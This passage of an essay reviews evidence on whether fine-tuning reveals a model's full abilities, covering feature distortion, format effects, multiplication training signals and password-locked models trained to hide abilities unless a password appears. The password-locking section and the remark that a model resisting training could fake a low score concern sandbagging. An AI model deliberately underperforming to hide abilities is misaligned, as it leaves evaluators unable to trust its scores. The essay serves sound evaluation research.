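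More pretraining can make fine-tuned models more likely to use the right rule. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) took versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of data, checked that each could represent both a grammatical feature and a surface feature, and fine-tuned them on data that fit either rule equally well. The models learned to represent grammatical features fairly early in pretraining, but needed far more data before they relied on them over surface features. Changing the fine-tuning method doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that models also tend to rely on features that are easier to extract when they learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

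### When the test data differ from the training data

Fine-tuning can even do worse than a linear probe on the same pretrained network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two on image recognition in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They trained on one kind of image and tested on both that kind and another. For example, a model trained to recognize bears from images of black bears and sloth bears also had to recognize brown bears and polar bears.

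| Method | Average accuracy, same kind of image | Average accuracy, different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning was two points better than the probe on familiar images and seven points worse on unfamiliar ones. The largest gap came from training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning got 55.5% and the probe 79.7%.

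A network with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is 20x₁ + 20x₂. Pretraining has given the network the feature 3x₁ + 3x₂, which is what the task needs apart from its scale. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at zero. x₂ is zero in all the training examples.

A linear probe can change only v. It learns v = 20/3, which gives the right answer for every input, including those with x₂ above zero.

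Fine-tuning changes v and the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ at the same time. Since x₂ is always zero in training, b₂ has no effect on the loss and stays at 3. If training takes very small steps, the difference b₁² − v² also stays the same. It starts at 3² − 0² = 9, and training ends when v·b₁ = 20. This gives b₁ = 5 and v = 4, because 25 − 16 = 9 and 4 × 5 = 20.

| Method | Feature | Head | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
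|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | 20 | 20 |
| Linear probe | 3x₁ + 3x₂ | 20/3 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning | 5x₁ + 3x₂ | 4 | 20 | 12 |

Fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly but stretches the feature in only one direction, so the head has the wrong scale for the other. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it also occurs in larger linear networks. Training the head first helps because if v starts at 20/3, the training loss is already zero and fine-tuning leaves the feature unchanged.

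In real networks, training for too long doesn't fully explain the distortion. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the learning rate and when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for the probe. Fine-tuning does worse than the probe only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. On a test set designed to closely resemble the training images, fine-tuning beat the probe by 92.3% to 82.7%.

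This is consistent with the upper-bound proof, which covers only a single distribution of examples. In the small network, the probe's solution is also available to fine-tuning, and it is the best one for inputs of both kinds. But all the training inputs had x₂ = 0, and the two solutions work equally well on those.

One of the results can't be due to a shift between training and test data, because Kumar and colleagues both trained and tested on sketches. Fine-tuning scored 84.5% and the probe 89.4%. The proof applies here, so the best available weights must score at least about 89%, and fine-tuning fell about five points short of that. Starting fine-tuning from the probe's head raised its score to 91.6%.

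A similar result for language is harder to interpret. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, tested GPT-2 on judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Fine-tuning got 84.1% and a linear probe 86.3%. But the fine-tuning data were 20,000 tweets labelled automatically by their emoticons, while the probe learned from 300 hand-labelled tweets from the same set as the test examples. The gap could therefore come from the data, the training method or both. It is fairer to compare the same probe trained on GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning. The probe got 86.3% before and 84.7% after, a difference small enough to be chance.

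### The format of the input

How researchers format a task can also limit what fine-tuning achieves. A 2024 experiment tested this on chess with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. The model received the moves of an unfinished game and had to supply the next one. Some versions presented the moves so far in a single block, while others split the same moves between alternating user messages and model replies.

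Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, depending on the format and the instructions. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between five versions of the instructions for the single-block format, and the five fine-tuned models often chose the same move. The models fine-tuned on alternating messages still made clearly more illegal moves than the single-block models. They also agreed with those models on a move less often than the single-block versions had agreed with each other before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning hadn't led the two groups to play the same way.

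Someone who had tried only the chat format would therefore have underestimated the model's chess ability. Even the best fine-tuned version may not have reached the limit of that ability. A sibling model that continues plain text made illegal moves only 0.1% to 0.25% of the time without fine-tuning, and none of the fine-tuned chat models matched it. The sibling has different weights, though, so its success doesn't prove that the chat model had the same ability.

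The experiment doesn't show that the chat format would have stayed worse with more training. GPT-3.5's pretraining data probably included many games in the single-block notation and few written as conversations, so the model may have needed more examples to connect the new format to what it had learned. Results also vary between fine-tuning runs, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have allowed only a restricted update to the model's weights. The experiment covered only one model and one game, so it doesn't measure how much format usually matters.

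### The training signal

In the cases so far, a different seed, training recipe or dataset could fix the failure. For multiplication, researchers had to change what the network was learning to predict. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer without writing out intermediate steps.

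To see why this is hard, write both numbers with the last digit first, as a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₀, b₁, b₂, b₃. The running sum at position k is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The answer's digit at position k is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the rest is carried to the next position. For 12 × 34, the running sums are:

- ĉ₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 0
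- ĉ₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 + 0 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1
- ĉ₂ = 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the digit is 4

The digits give 408 when read from last to first. With four-digit numbers, the middle digits depend on many products and on carries from all earlier positions.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 problems in three ways:

| Training signal | Answers completely right |
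|---|---|
| Digits of the answer only | about 1% |
| Written working, removed bit by bit during training | 100% |
| Digits of the answer, plus predicting each running sum | 99% |

With ordinary training, the network learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third, but never the remaining four. Its accuracy on individual digits stayed at about 81% even when it trained more than four times as long, and a network with 12 layers did no better. Linear probes read the running sums far more accurately from the network trained on written intermediate steps than from the ordinary one.

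The architecture can reach 100% accuracy, so some set of weights solves the task, and the 1% result was a failure of training. Adding layers and training longer didn't help, and there is no evidence that trying more random seeds would have. Giving the network information about the intermediate steps did help, but this came close to teaching it the method, which the researchers could do only because they already knew how to multiply.

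Bai and colleagues call the ordinary method "standard fine-tuning", but these networks started from random weights and had no pretrained ability that training could have failed to use. The experiment therefore tests only the assumption that training finds a solution if one exists. Ordinary training does not always fail at multiplication, since other researchers had reached 95% with a model of 2 billion parameters.

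Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the view that dependencies between distant digits make multiplication hard. Wei wrote the products of binary digits in a grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the steps from numbers of up to 6 bits and then multiplied numbers of 4,096 bits without a mistake in the tests. But Wei had trained it to predict one correct step at a time, so this result also depends on a much more helpful training signal. Wei agrees that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length, and describes other work that raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining several training techniques.

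### Hiding an ability and looking for it

When fine-tuning fails on a natural task, nobody can be sure whether the model had the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

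The tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A few solved examples in the prompt did not recover the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually did. For the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains much less information than a program.

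Fine-tuning also brought back abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored the model's ability in the others, and this often worked even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password. But demonstrations from a subject they hadn't locked did little to restore the locked ones.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often scored far below what they achieved with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a safety test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

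Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can fall short if the model can't imitate them well. When a locked model was trained to explain mistakes in programs, training on the reference explanations left a large performance gap. Training on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed almost all of that gap.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way of checking answers. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model already answered correctly often enough without the password. It worked much worse on mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia 1B, which rarely solves such problems. It failed completely when the locked model produced random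 text.

The number of attempts explains this. Fifty rounds of 640 answers make 32,000 answers. If the model is right once in 1,000 tries, it will produce about 32 correct answers to learn from. If it is right once in 100,000 tries, there is a 73% chance that none of the 32,000 will be correct, in which case there is nothing to reward during training.

These results probably make recovery look easier than it would be for a naturally hidden ability. The researchers had trained the models to perform well with the password, so the good behavior was recent and easy to reach. The weaker models had also trained on good answers, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. To check the first concern, Greenblatt and colleagues used an artificial task and locked a small transformer from the start of its training instead of afterwards. Recovery still worked, but it took two to four times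 as many demonstrations. If a model could resist its training, a low score would not establish that it lacks the ability, because the resistance could also have caused the score.

### The best of many attempts

Defenders of the upper bound can accept all these failures and reply that their claim concerns the best result of many serious attempts, not the result of one run. If skilled researchers try hard to train a model to do something and never succeed, the model probably can't do it.

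This reply works well for some of the cases and less well for others:

| Cause of failure | Would more seeds help? | What raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training | Yes | Smaller early steps, longer training |
| Shortcut | Partly: the best of 100 runs got 66% | Training examples that contradict the shortcut |
| Distorted features | Unlikely: most gaps exceeded the variation between seeds | Training the head first |
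| Unsuitable format | Unknown | Writing the moves in one block |
| Unsuitable training signal | Unlikely: longer training and a larger network failed too | Predicting the running sums |
| Reinforcement learning from a very weak start | Unlikely | Good demonstrations |

Repeating a run helps only if the runs fail independently, so varying the attempts matters more than adding to their number. If 60% of runs collapse because of an unlucky seed, the chance that ten in a row collapse is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But ten networks learning multiplication from the answers alone would probably all fail for the same reason.

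Researchers have no complete list of things to vary in fine-tuning, or of labels to try with a probe. Bai and colleagues found a signal that worked because they knew which intermediate sums the network needed. For a task they understand less well, researchers might never think of the right signal. Limited knowledge also restricts demonstrations. If a model is better at a task than any person or other model, nobody can supply demonstrations as good as the model's own best work. Researchers would then have to rely on reinforcement learning, which may never produce a first success.

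So I would treat the best result from many varied attempts as an estimate of what training can achieve, and later attempts may raise it. The estimate is most trustworthy when good demonstrations are available, since fine-tuning with them recovered nearly everything that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden. It is least trustworthy for abilities that the testers themselves lack.

A credible negative result needs to report the score and the final training loss of every run, because they point to different causes:

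- If the model hasn't learned its own training examples, the training itself has probably failed, as it did for the collapsed BERT runs.
- If it has learned them but does badly on new examples of the same kind, it may have memorized them or had too few.
- If it does well on those new examples and badly on a different kind, it may have learned a shortcut or distorted its features.

Only after ruling out these explanations does a low score start to look like a missing ability.

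The report should also include the score from training only the head, on the same test examples. It should say which learning rates, training lengths, formats and signals the researchers tried, and how accuracy changed with the number of training examples, because a score that was still rising when the data ran out is not a limit. If the researchers used demonstrations, the report should say who or what produced them and how good they were. If they used reinforcement learning, it should give the model's success rate before training and the number of answers the model produced.

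When researchers fine-tune a model many times, the highest score is partly luck. They should therefore choose the best run on one set of examples and report its score on another, as the results for BERT-base show.

Researchers can use password-locking as a positive control. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, they can hide a comparable one in a copy of the model and check that their fine-tuning procedure recovers it. They need the same kind of control when a probe fails.
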